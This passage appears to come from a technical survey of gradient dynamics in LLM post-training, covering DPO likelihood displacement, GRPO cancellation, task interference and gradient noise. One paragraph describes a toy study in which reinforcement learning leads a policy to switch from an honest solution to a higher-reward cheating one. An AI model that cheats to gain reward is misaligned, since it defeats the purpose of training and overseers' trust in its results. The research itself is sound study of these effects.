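| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

In the third row, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

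This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' one-word experiment, in which the chosen response gained. Their theory for that case froze the features. If we also treat the features h as trainable, as Razin and colleagues do, the preferred token changes by

Δ log π(y₊) ≈ ηc [‖h‖² (1 − π(y₊) + π(y₋)) + (w₊ − w̄) · (w₊ − w₋)]

Here w₊ and w₋ are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix, and w̄ is the average row under the model's predictions. The first part comes from the output matrix and is never negative. The second part comes from the features and can be negative when w₊ and w₋ are similar. The second part also helps explain what happens to "Yes", because updating the features favours tokens whose rows align with w₊ − w₋. Subtracting the row for "Never" from the row for "No" may remove much of what they share, so the remaining direction need not favour negative answers.

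For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two responses are to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = (Σ h₊) · (Σ h₋) − ‖Σ h₊‖²

The sums run over the features at every token of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is the DPO condition g₊ · g₋ − ‖g₊‖² in the output-layer proxy, with every residual inner product replaced by 1. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability.

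To test whether the CHES score predicts when preferred responses lose probability, "Unintentional Unalignment" ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by that score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred responses' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the low-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits separating two responses nor the similarity of their final features predicted the falls.

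Setting all residual inner products to 1 is a crude approximation, because Cheng and colleagues found most of them close to zero. It also makes the score sensitive to response length. More than 99% of the feature inner products in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a pair tends to score high when the rejected response is longer. Some of the score's success may therefore come from length alone. However, longer responses also tend to have score vectors with larger norms, and the exact condition requires the rejected response's score vector to have a larger norm.

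Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated itself. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rates no longer dropped. This filtering worked better than adding a supervised term for the preferred responses. Displacement can therefore occur even when a model trains on its own responses, although the model moves away from its original samples as DPO continues.

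### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

GRPO generates new responses throughout training, so it rarely penalises responses that the current model would almost never produce. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether its penalties still lower the probability of correct responses or keep it from rising much. They call either outcome lazy likelihood displacement.

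For GRPO the condition takes a simple form. If a fraction p of the rollouts in a group is correct and we ignore the division by response length, each correct rollout changes by

Δ log π(yᵢ) ≈ η √(p(1 − p)) × (average K with correct rollouts − average K with incorrect rollouts)

The probability of a correct rollout falls if its average kernel with the incorrect rollouts is larger than its average kernel with the correct ones, including itself.

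Deng and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per maths question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question they reset the model, took one GRPO step and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct rollouts. They then repeated the step with all negative advantages set to zero, which removed the penalties on incorrect rollouts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the ordinary step made the correct rollouts less likely on a large share of the questions. Removing the penalties led to much larger gains in log-probability for this model and for Qwen2.5-0.5B. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the results were mixed, and on some questions the penalties helped.

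The smallest gains came on questions where the incorrect rollouts were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. One question was how many odd numbers are also primes below 30. An incorrect rollout listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of such a response equally, including the correct steps.

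Each token of an incorrect rollout can therefore be scored by summing its output-layer proxy with every token of the correct rollouts. A large positive score means penalising the token should make the correct rollouts less likely. In the example, "odd", "prime" and "intersection" had high scores. A related score for whole questions identified five or six of the ten questions with the smallest gains, compared with about two expected from random choice.

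The remedy, called negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the tokens of correct rollouts support other correct rollouts. In the one-step test, removing the penalty from these tokens improved the result on every question, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the score identifies influential tokens. Full training runs gave the following average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

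| Model and training data | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are small and come partly from tiny test sets. In the last row, the average rose mainly because accuracy on AMC went from 35.0% to 47.5%, which is five more correct answers out of 40. Accuracy fell on the two largest benchmarks. The choice of tokens seems to matter, because reducing the penalty on all incorrect tokens gave 40.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, below plain GRPO. Training without any penalties gave 39.8%.

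### Search agents

Penalties on correct steps may matter more when a model acts in several stages. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results. GRPO often fails in this setting, and rewards suddenly drop to zero. In one run, the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat, then declined from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. The log-probability then fell sharply, gradients grew very large and training collapsed. In one-step tests from checkpoints in this last phase, the correct rollouts became less likely on more than half of the questions.

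A rollout can contain a good search and still end in a wrong answer. By step 140, in about 60% of incorrect rollouts, the first query retrieved the same documents as a query in a correct rollout. GRPO penalised those queries because the final answer was wrong. The log-probability of first queries also fell faster than that of the next action.

Their remedy adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the log-probability of an action in a rollout with zero or positive advantage, and applies it only to the tokens whose log-probability fell. Without the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200, but with a strong enough penalty, training was still stable at step 500. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 48.0% with the penalty, compared with 35.0% for the best GRPO checkpoint before the collapse.

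These results suggest that the remedy is useful, but they are weaker evidence about what causes the collapse. The added penalty also limits how far the model can move, so it could stabilise training for other reasons. Earlier work attributed the collapse to the mismatch between generation and training software. The entropy of the model's predictions rose sharply before the collapse, whereas squeezing should lower it. Rising entropy better fits the first penalty row of the four-token table, where the update penalises a high-probability token, such as part of a good query.

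### Interference between correct and incorrect rollouts

For responses that the model samples itself, there is a limit to how much incorrect rollouts can hold back correct ones on average. Let p now be the model's probability of answering the prompt correctly, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average scores of its correct and incorrect responses. Since the score averages to zero over all responses, pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋ = 0. For a correct and an incorrect response sampled independently, the average kernel is therefore

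E[K] = μ₊ · μ₋ = −(p / (1 − p)) ‖μ₊‖²

To first order, penalising incorrect rollouts helps correct ones on average, although it can hurt particular ones. If the first two tokens in the four-token example are correct and the last two are wrong, penalising the fourth lowers the second token's probability from 0.20 to 0.139, but raises the total probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.94. DPO has no such guarantee, because its pairs are fixed and need not represent what the model would currently generate.

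By this argument, the one-step results of Deng, Ren and colleagues are surprising, because removing the penalties should on average make the gains smaller. But the argument assumes small, plain gradient steps and responses sampled exactly from the model's own distribution. If the optimizer fixes the length of the step, as Adam roughly does on its first step, an update without penalties uses the whole step to raise the probability of correct responses. Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens more frequent, would also make the average nonzero. The comparison shows that penalties can reduce the gains of correct responses in practice, but not that the kernels are positive on average.

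Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, considered whether the same interference explains why models fail to learn some problems. They studied maths problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of these were still below 10% after training, even though the model had sometimes been rewarded for correct answers. They tried interventions against three possible causes: too few correct rollouts, suppression of updates by clipping and the KL penalty, and interference between correct and incorrect rollouts. None improved performance on these problems. The researchers instead point to the problems' low gradient similarity to the rest of the training data, which a later section covers.

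The result on interference is unsurprising given the zero-average argument. When the probability of a correct response is p = 0.05, the average kernel between correct and incorrect responses is only −0.053 ‖μ₊‖², so on hard problems the two groups barely affect each other on average.

Individual tokens can still interfere strongly, because the kernel of two rollouts is a sum over pairs of tokens, and large terms of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose an incorrect rollout repeats correct steps from a correct rollout. Pairs of matching tokens contribute a total of +10 to their kernel, and pairs where the two solutions diverge contribute −9. The kernel is then 1, so with η|A| = 0.01 the penalty lowers the correct rollout's log-probability by only 0.01. The matching tokens lower it by 0.10, and the diverging tokens raise it by 0.09. NTHR is designed to remove the decrease and keep the increase.

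The token-level and rollout-level findings are therefore compatible. They also concern different outcomes. Deng, Ren and colleagues measured the log-probability of particular correct rollouts after one step, while Chen and colleagues measured success on hard problems over a whole training run. A model can assign less probability to one correct solution and still answer the question correctly more often.

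## How effects add and cancel within a training batch

A training batch can contain a thousand rollouts, and each changes the log-probability of every observed pair. Some changes add up and others cancel. The easiest case to work out is the average over everything the model might sample for one prompt.

### Why likelier answers pull ahead

Suppose a prompt has a few possible answers, each with its own free logit, and the baseline is the expected reward. If the model samples answer o, the step changes the logits by ηA_o(e_o − π). When we average over samples, the π term drops out, because the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero. The expected change in the logit of answer i is

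E[Δzᵢ] = ηπᵢAᵢ

where πᵢ is the answer's probability and Aᵢ its advantage. Two answers with the same reward have the same advantage, but the model samples the likelier one more often, so its logit rises faster.

Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and rewards 1, 1 and 0. The expected reward is 0.4, so the advantages are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4. With η = 1, the logits change on average by 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24, so the new probabilities are about 0.383, 0.113 and 0.504. Both right answers become more likely, but the ratio of their probabilities grows from 3 to 3.4. If we follow the average update in very small steps until the wrong answer is down to 1%, the right answers end up at about 95% and 4%. The less likely one started at 10%, so it loses more than half of its probability even though it has the same reward as the other.

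Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used this toy model in a 2026 blog post to study how a model's initial tendencies affect the outcome of reinforcement learning. The post proves that with very small steps, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers keeps growing if those probabilities start out unequal. If they start out equal, the outcome depends on chance. In simulations with small groups of samples, whichever good answer came up more often in the first few steps tended to pull ahead, so identical starting points led to very different final policies. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced these differences.

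A policy can also learn a response that starts out more likely before it learns one with a higher reward. Geodesic gave an honest solution an average reward of 0.8 and a cheating one a reward of 1. When cheating started out rare, the policy learned the honest solution first and switched to cheating only after much more training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar case, with one best answer, one slightly worse answer and many worthless ones. It proves that exact policy-gradient training can reach the best answer only after first making it exponentially less likely than it was under the initial policy.

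The toy model has a single prompt, so it leaves out influence between prompts. It also follows the average update, whereas a real step uses a handful of rollouts per prompt. We go back to the gradient kernel to include both the influence between prompts and the sampling of rollouts.

### The covariance identity

In GRPO, the advantages of a prompt's G rollouts sum to zero. The update is therefore a contrast between rollouts, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out. Let Kᵢ be the kernel of rollout i with some observed pair, which may belong to any prompt, and let K̄ be the group's average kernel. Ignoring length normalization for now, the group changes the observed log-probability by

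Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ (η/G) Σᵢ AᵢKᵢ = (η/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ(Kᵢ − K̄) = η Cov(A, K)

We can subtract K̄ because it is multiplied by the sum of the advantages, which is zero. The covariance is taken over the rollouts in the group. Cheng and colleagues derive the same identity for the component of the update along any direction in parameter space.

The identity means that a kernel shared equally by all rollouts has no effect. In the following example, η is 0.01 and one of four rollouts succeeds:

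| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Kernel with observed pair | Advantage × kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 12 | 20.78 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 11 | −6.35 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 10 | −5.77 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 9 | −5.20 |

The last column sums to 3.46, so the observed log-probability rises by 0.01 × 3.46/4, or about 0.009. Subtracting 10 from every kernel gives the same answer. If we trained on the successful rollout alone, with the same advantage, the rise would be 0.052, six times as large.

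The observed log-probability can fall even when the kernel with the successful rollout is positive. If that kernel were 8 instead of 12, it would be below the failures' average of 10, and the log-probability would fall by 0.009. For rewards of 1 and 0, the covariance equals √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the average kernel with correct rollouts and the average kernel with incorrect ones, where p is the fraction of rollouts that are correct. The previous section applied this formula to the group's own rollouts, but it holds for any observed pair.

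Shared parts cancel in the gradient before the optimizer rescales it, so they also cancel under Adam. To calculate the remaining effect under Adam, we replace each kernel with its preconditioned version.

The score averages to zero over the model's own samples, so rollouts of the same prompt have no common direction on average. A particular group can still share something by chance, such as a phrase that appears in all eight rollouts although the model would normally use it only half the time. Zero-sum advantages cancel the shared part of the scores. Like any baseline, this makes the update less noisy without changing its average much. The cancellation has a larger effect if the training system samples at a lower temperature than the model's own distribution, because the scores then have a common direction, towards sharper predictions, which the advantages remove.

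Mishra and colleagues measured how much rollouts' gradients overlap for a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems. They stacked the rollouts' contributions to a layer's gradient into a matrix and computed its effective rank. The result was about 2, whereas eight orthogonal contributions of equal size would give 8. Uneven advantages explain part of the difference, since a group with one failure has an effective rank of 3.5 even if all its scores are orthogonal and equally long. The remaining difference suggests that the rollouts' gradients overlap considerably, or that a few of them are much larger than the others.

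When rollouts begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same context and therefore the same scores, so their advantages add exactly. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO in effect gives each shared token the average advantage of the rollouts that share it. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and one of the successes has the same opening as three failures. The average reward after that opening is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the group. Dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation, 0.5, gives the opening tokens an advantage of −0.5. The update pushes their probabilities down even though one of the rollouts containing them succeeded. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

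### Unequal lengths and split groups

Sullivan and Koller's result holds only if every token in the group has the same weight before multiplication by the advantage. The original GRPO instead divides each rollout's contribution by that rollout's length. When lengths differ, the choice of weighting determines which kinds of shared material cancel.

Suppose the successful rollout in the four-rollout example has 100 tokens and each failure has 200. Imagine two kinds of overlap. In one, every token of every rollout has the same kernel κ with the observed pair, perhaps because of a common style. In the other, all four rollouts share only a 50-token opening, and each of its tokens has kernel κ. The table gives the resulting change in the observed log-probability, divided by η:

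| Shared material | Average over all tokens | Average within each rollout, then across rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | −0.25κ | 0 |
| A 50-token opening | 0 | +0.11κ |

Neither averaging rule cancels both kinds of overlap, the shared style and the shared opening. Averaging over all tokens gives the long failures extra weight, so a style common to all rollouts becomes less likely if κ is positive. Averaging within rollouts fixes this, but the opening then makes up half of the short success and only a quarter of each long failure, so the reward for it outweighs the penalties.

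The bias from averaging over all tokens can destabilise training. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled one rollout per prompt and subtracted the batch's mean reward from each rollout's reward. They show that averaging over all tokens then makes the token weights sum to the covariance between reward and length, divided by the mean length. Failures ran longer than successes, so negative updates outweighed positive ones. After they switched a run to averaging over all tokens, responses grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. Averaging within each rollout kept training stable.

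In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that averages over all tokens separately for successful and failed rollouts, then weights the two averages by the number of rollouts in each set. This gave the best final accuracy in three of four combinations of model and training data, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. In the fourth, it was 0.2 points behind averaging within rollouts.

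Splitting a group between minibatches, the smaller sets of samples that each get their own update, also weakens cancellation. Suppose rollouts 1 and 2 in the example form one minibatch and rollouts 3 and 4 the next, and each step averages over its two rollouts. The kernel of about 10 that all four share no longer cancels within a step. To first order, the observed log-probability rises by 0.072 in one step and falls by 0.055 in the other. The net rise of 0.017 is the same as two steps on the whole group would give, but it is now the difference between two larger changes. The shared parts may not cancel completely, because the parameters, importance ratios and optimizer state change between the steps.

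### Token flipping

If tokens are strongly coupled, a token's own advantage should be a poor predictor of how its log-probability changes. Cheng and colleagues tested this during GRPO training of three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They computed the log-probability of every token in the batch before and after a single step, and counted a token as boosted or suppressed if its log-probability rose or fell by more than one millionth.

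Cheng and colleagues found that nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own advantage, which they call token flipping. Successful and failed rollouts had very similar shares of boosted and suppressed tokens, and the changes were similar in size. When the researchers left the failed rollouts out of the update, most of the flipping disappeared.

These results are good evidence that coupling matters. The comparison without failures also fits the output-layer proxy, in which two occurrences of the same token never oppose each other when their features have a positive inner product, so if all advantages are positive, most of the coupling raises tokens' log-probabilities. But token flipping doesn't show that the coupling helps the model learn, because it would occur whether the coupling was useful or mostly noise.

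### The cancellation hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues propose that cancellation helps GRPO assign credit to individual tokens, although the rewards cover only whole rollouts. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome. According to their cancellation hypothesis, the opposing signals cancel for tokens that appear in both successful and failed rollouts, while tokens more specific to success keep their reinforcement.

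The covariance identity implies that, to first order, whatever all rollouts share equally cancels. What remains is not necessarily useful, because a phrase can be more common in one group's successful rollouts by chance, and the update will still reinforce it.

To see what cancellation removes, Cheng and colleagues compared two updates from the same checkpoint and batch, one using all rollouts and one using only the successful ones. They grouped the boosted tokens by part of speech. The update on successes alone mostly boosted formatting and template tokens, such as symbols and determiners. With failures included, more of the boost went to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning. Because the updates differed only in which rollouts they included, the comparison tests whether failures cancel the reinforcement of common tokens. However, part of speech is only a rough proxy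 for what rollouts share.

The zero average of the score limits what we can conclude from the comparison. In the previous section's notation, where p is the model's probability of success and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of correct and incorrect responses, it implies that

μ₊ − μ₋ = μ₊ / (1 − p)

With many rollouts sampled from the current model, including the failures therefore changes the length of a prompt's update but not its direction. The difference in boosted tokens must come from the chance make-up of each batch, or from the different weights on easy and hard prompts. This is evidence that cancellation reduces noise, but not that it adds information that successful rollouts alone could never provide.

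Cheng and colleagues also tested whether boosted tokens are better choices than suppressed ones. For each token they tested, they generated 256 continuations with that token in place and 256 from the point just before it, and compared the success rates. They corrected for continuations in the second set that began with the same token. On average, boosted tokens had a higher estimated value than suppressed ones in both successful and failed rollouts. The gap grew when they increased the batch size from 16 to 96 or the number of rollouts per prompt from 1 to 8.

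At a success rate of 50%, the estimate for a single token has a standard error of about 0.04 even before the correction, so only averages over many tokens are reliable. The gap may also have a simpler explanation, since any update that follows the gradient of expected reward should, on average, favour tokens that lead to higher reward, regardless of which effects cancel. The result within failed rollouts is more informative because every token there has a negative advantage, so only coupling can separate the better tokens from the worse ones.

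Other studies suggest that effects on the parts shared by successful and failed rollouts do not always cancel fully. Sullivan and Koller treat the penalty on a successful rollout's opening as a defect of GRPO. The lazy likelihood displacement described earlier also arises when failed rollouts resemble correct ones. *ResRL* weakens penalties on tokens whose features resemble those in correct rollouts, and its average maths score with Qwen3-4B was 57.0%, compared with 53.1% for GRPO. If rewards and penalties on shared tokens balanced, weakening only the penalties should upset that balance. But *ResRL* also changes other parts of the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weakening the penalties.

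### Keeping groups together

If cancellation is useful, keeping a prompt's rollouts in the same update should improve training. In Cheng and colleagues' setup, each round of sampling produces 1,024 rollouts, eight for each of 128 prompts, and the software splits them into four minibatches without regard to the prompt. They tested two changes:

- Query-preserved minibatching puts all rollouts of a prompt in the same minibatch.
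- Reward-balanced batching collects rollouts until successes and failures each make up a minimum share of the batch. The minimum was 50% for two of the models, which means an exact balance, and 25% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Query-preserved | Reward-balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 45.0% |
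| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the largest gains, but they come partly from avoiding the collapse that occurred in its ordinary GRPO run. For the other two models, the combined gains are 4.2 and 1.7 points.

Query-preserved minibatching is the cleaner test because it uses the same rollouts and changes only which of them share a step. It raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 4.5 points, as the hypothesis predicts, but accuracy on AIME25, a small set of competition problems, fell slightly for all three models.

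The gains from reward balancing are harder to attribute to cancellation. A group's advantages sum to zero at any success rate, so shared parts cancel just as well with one success in eight as with four. Reward balancing also discards some rollouts, which changes which prompts the model trains on. When Cheng and colleagues added it to query-preserved minibatching, accuracy rose by another 0.6 to 2.7 points, but better-chosen training data could account for that gain.

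They also tried the opposite, putting successful and failed rollouts in separate minibatches, and performance dropped substantially. This suggests that the two kinds should share a minibatch, but a minibatch of only failed rollouts could destabilise training for other reasons.

A comparison by Hu and colleagues suggests that cancellation between rollouts of the same prompt isn't essential. Each update used 128 rollouts, either one for each of 128 prompts or four for each of 32. With one rollout per prompt, the batch-mean baseline still cancels effects shared by the whole batch, but there is no second rollout to cancel effects specific to a prompt. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was within 0.5 points of its accuracy when trained with four rollouts per prompt. Using four times as many prompts per update may have made up for the lost cancellation, so the two findings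 don't necessarily conflict.

### Conflict between tasks

Cancellation might also explain why reinforcement learning on one task often does little damage to others. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths, science, code and logic, one after another, and measured its accuracy on each:

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
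|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning in stages | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| GRPO in stages | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the four tasks mixed together, rather than in sequence, improved all of them. The damage therefore seems to come from later stages overwriting what the model learned in earlier ones.

Their explanation starts from the zero-sum property. They split each rollout's score into the group's average score and a residual, δᵢ = gᵢ − ḡ. The average drops out of a GRPO update, so only the residuals contribute to the inner product between the updates for two tasks. Suppose the mean squared length of the residuals is at most V₁² on one task and V₂² on the other. GRPO's standardised advantages have a mean square of 1, so if the researchers sample the two tasks independently, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality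 gives

|expected inner product of the two GRPO gradients| ≤ V₁V₂

Supervised fine-tuning does not remove the average, and the corresponding bound is M₁M₂, where M₁² and M₂² are upper bounds on the mean squared length of the full scores on the supplied responses.

Both bounds are correct, but they only limit how large the interference can be. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the actual interference is smaller or that the gradients are close to orthogonal. Two short gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, and an optimizer like Adam can turn short gradients into long steps.

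Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured the relevant quantities. The values are orders of magnitude, except for the lengths of the supervised scores and updates:

| Quantity | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of score | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Length of residual | – | 0.01 |
| Cosine between scores from different tasks | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Length of total parameter update | 7.4 | 0.01 |
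| Cosine between total updates for different tasks | 0.1 to 1 | 0.00001 |

The measurements clearly show that updates are smaller and less aligned under GRPO, but it is less clear that the zero-sum advantages are the cause. If the model samples from its own distribution, its average score is zero, so with 16 rollouts the residuals should be about 97% as long as the scores. Zhu and colleagues found them only about a tenth as long. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which creates a common direction for the advantages to remove, but it is not obvious that this direction should be so dominant.

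The contrast with supervised fine-tuning may depend more on the source of the responses. A teacher's responses can contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which produces scores with large norms and a nonzero average. Zhu and colleagues give this as their other mechanism. In a supplementary argument, they assume that the scores on all tasks share one dominant direction, which averaging preserves and zero-sum advantages remove. The cosine between supervised scores from different tasks would then be close to 1, but the measured value is about 0.1.

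The experiment also changed more than the training method. The supervised runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, and different maths and code datasets. Their total updates were hundreds of times as long. Even if the directions were equally aligned, updates that much longer would do more damage to other tasks. Comparing the two methods on the same prompts, with updates of equal length, would separate the effect of direction from that of length.

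Near-orthogonality also cannot explain why GRPO improved performance on other tasks. GRPO on maths alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, but if each update pointed along its own task's reward gradient, orthogonal updates would neither help nor harm another task to first order. Some of the training's effect must therefore carry over in ways that the cosine between total updates does not measure.

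Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether changes from different tasks can coexist, by training a separate copy of the model on each task and adding up the parameter changes. The combined GRPO model kept about 94% of the performance of the single-task models, compared with 65% for supervised fine-tuning. But combining GRPO training on maths with GRPO training on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes lowered performance by 4.0% on maths and 6.0% on the games, relative to the single-task models. The advantages summed to zero there too, so the zero-sum property alone does not prevent tasks from interfering.

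## How strongly prompts influence one another in practice

Training on a single problem can change a model's answers to many other prompts, yet the previous section reported cosine similarities near zero between GRPO gradients from different tasks. Whether these findings conflict depends on what a measured similarity between two prompts represents.

### What researchers measure

The kernel K compares two responses. To compare two prompts, researchers usually average the gradient over several rollouts of each prompt. Some average all rollouts, weighted by their advantages, and others average only the correct ones. They compare the two averages by inner product or cosine similarity. Some use every parameter, while others save memory with a LoRA adapter or keep only the largest entries of each gradient.

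On average, leaving out incorrect rollouts changes only the length of a prompt's gradient, not its direction (see the previous section). But if the model solves a prompt 4% of the time, 200 rollouts contain only about eight correct ones, so the average of their gradients is very noisy.

### Why noise pulls cosines towards zero

Let μ and μ′ be the true average gradients of two prompts, and let ĝ and ĝ′ be estimates that each average n independent rollouts. The noise in one estimate is independent of the noise in the other, so the expected inner product is still μ · μ′. But the noise makes each estimate longer:

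E‖ĝ‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of a single rollout's gradient, summed over all parameters. The cosine is an unbiased inner product divided by two inflated lengths, so it comes out too close to zero.

As a made-up example, suppose the true cosine is 0.5, both true gradients have a squared norm of 1, and σ² is 20 for both prompts.

| Rollouts averaged per prompt | Expected squared norm | Approximate measured cosine |
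|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 65 | 1.31 | 0.38 |
| 325 | 1.06 | 0.47 |

The true similarity is the same in every row. But if one group of prompts had 8 usable rollouts per prompt and another had 65, the measured similarity between gradients would be 2.7 times as high in the second group.

We can correct for sampling noise by estimating each prompt's gradient twice, from separate sets of rollouts. Without noise, the two estimates would have a cosine of 1, but with eight rollouts in each set the measured cosine is about 0.29. Dividing the measured cosine between two different prompts' gradients, 0.14, by 0.29 recovers the true cosine of about 0.5.

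A small cosine can still matter over many training steps. Each step uses only a few rollouts per prompt, so most of its movement may be noise. That noise largely averages out across steps, while a consistent inner product keeps adding up.

### Hard problems as gradient outliers

Chen and colleagues used gradient cosines to explain why some hard maths problems resist training. They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time, and unlearnable if it stayed below 10% despite at least one reward during training. They trained each model three times and kept only the problems that fell into the same group every time:

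| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Without a reward in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The gradient analysis used 100 problems each from the easy, learnable and unlearnable groups, with 1,000 rollouts per problem sampled from the untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B. It averaged the gradient over the tokens of each correct rollout, then over the correct rollouts for each problem, and computed cosines between problems. The gradients were taken with respect to the parameters of a fixed, randomly initialised LoRA adapter. On this model, the adapter's cosines correlated highly with those computed from all parameters.

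Easy problems had gradients very similar to one another, with cosine similarities above 0.7. Unlearnable problems had much lower similarities with every group, including other unlearnable problems. The gap remained after 50 training steps. The ordering was the same for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although the similarities between its easy problems were mostly below 0.6.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the model represents unlearnable problems badly. To test whether closely related problems would help, they had GPT-5 write five variants of each problem. One original asked for the positive integer x with x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379², and its variants mostly changed the number or the letter. The reported cosine with the variants was only 0.30. GPT-5 also split problems into subproblems. The model learned these easily during training, but its success on the original problems barely improved.

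Noise could produce much of this gradient pattern. Problems that the model rarely solves yield few correct rollouts, so their gradient estimates are noisy. This noise shrinks all of a problem's cosine similarities by the same factor, including those with near-copies. Among unlearnable problems, similarity to the variants correlated strongly with similarity to the rest of the training data. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the problems are inherently distinct, but noise would also cause this correlation.

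The same caution applies to their result on mid-training, an extra stage of training before reinforcement learning. Two models mid-trained on 20 billion tokens had higher cosine similarity between gradients on hard problems than the Llama model they came from. If mid-training also made correct answers more common, that alone would have raised the similarity.

Dividing by response length makes the update favour shorter correct answers over longer ones, because the average of R/T times the score, where R is the reward and T the number of tokens, is the gradient of the expected value of R/T. This preference could be common to many prompts and might explain some of the similarity among easy problems.

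Two other experiments suggest that the slow learning is real. In one, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on correct responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. The small model improved on easy and learnable problems but hardly on unlearnable ones. In the other, they ran GRPO on unlearnable problems alone, with 64 rollouts per problem, and the reward did not rise meaningfully. Low similarity to other prompts can't fully explain these results, because the model was training on the problems themselves.

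### Matching the number of rollouts

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 problems and five training runs. The average reward on the unlearnable problems rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 for learnable problems and 0.380 for easy ones, so "slow to learn" describes them better than "unlearnable".

The group of problems labelled unlearnable was also unstable. Of the same 292 hard problems, 74 were labelled unlearnable when the original rule was applied to all five runs, since that rule excludes a problem if it earned no reward in at least one run. Excluding only problems that earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228. Evaluating the same model twice with 32 rollouts per problem produced almost as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models, so much of the disagreement between runs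 came from sampling.

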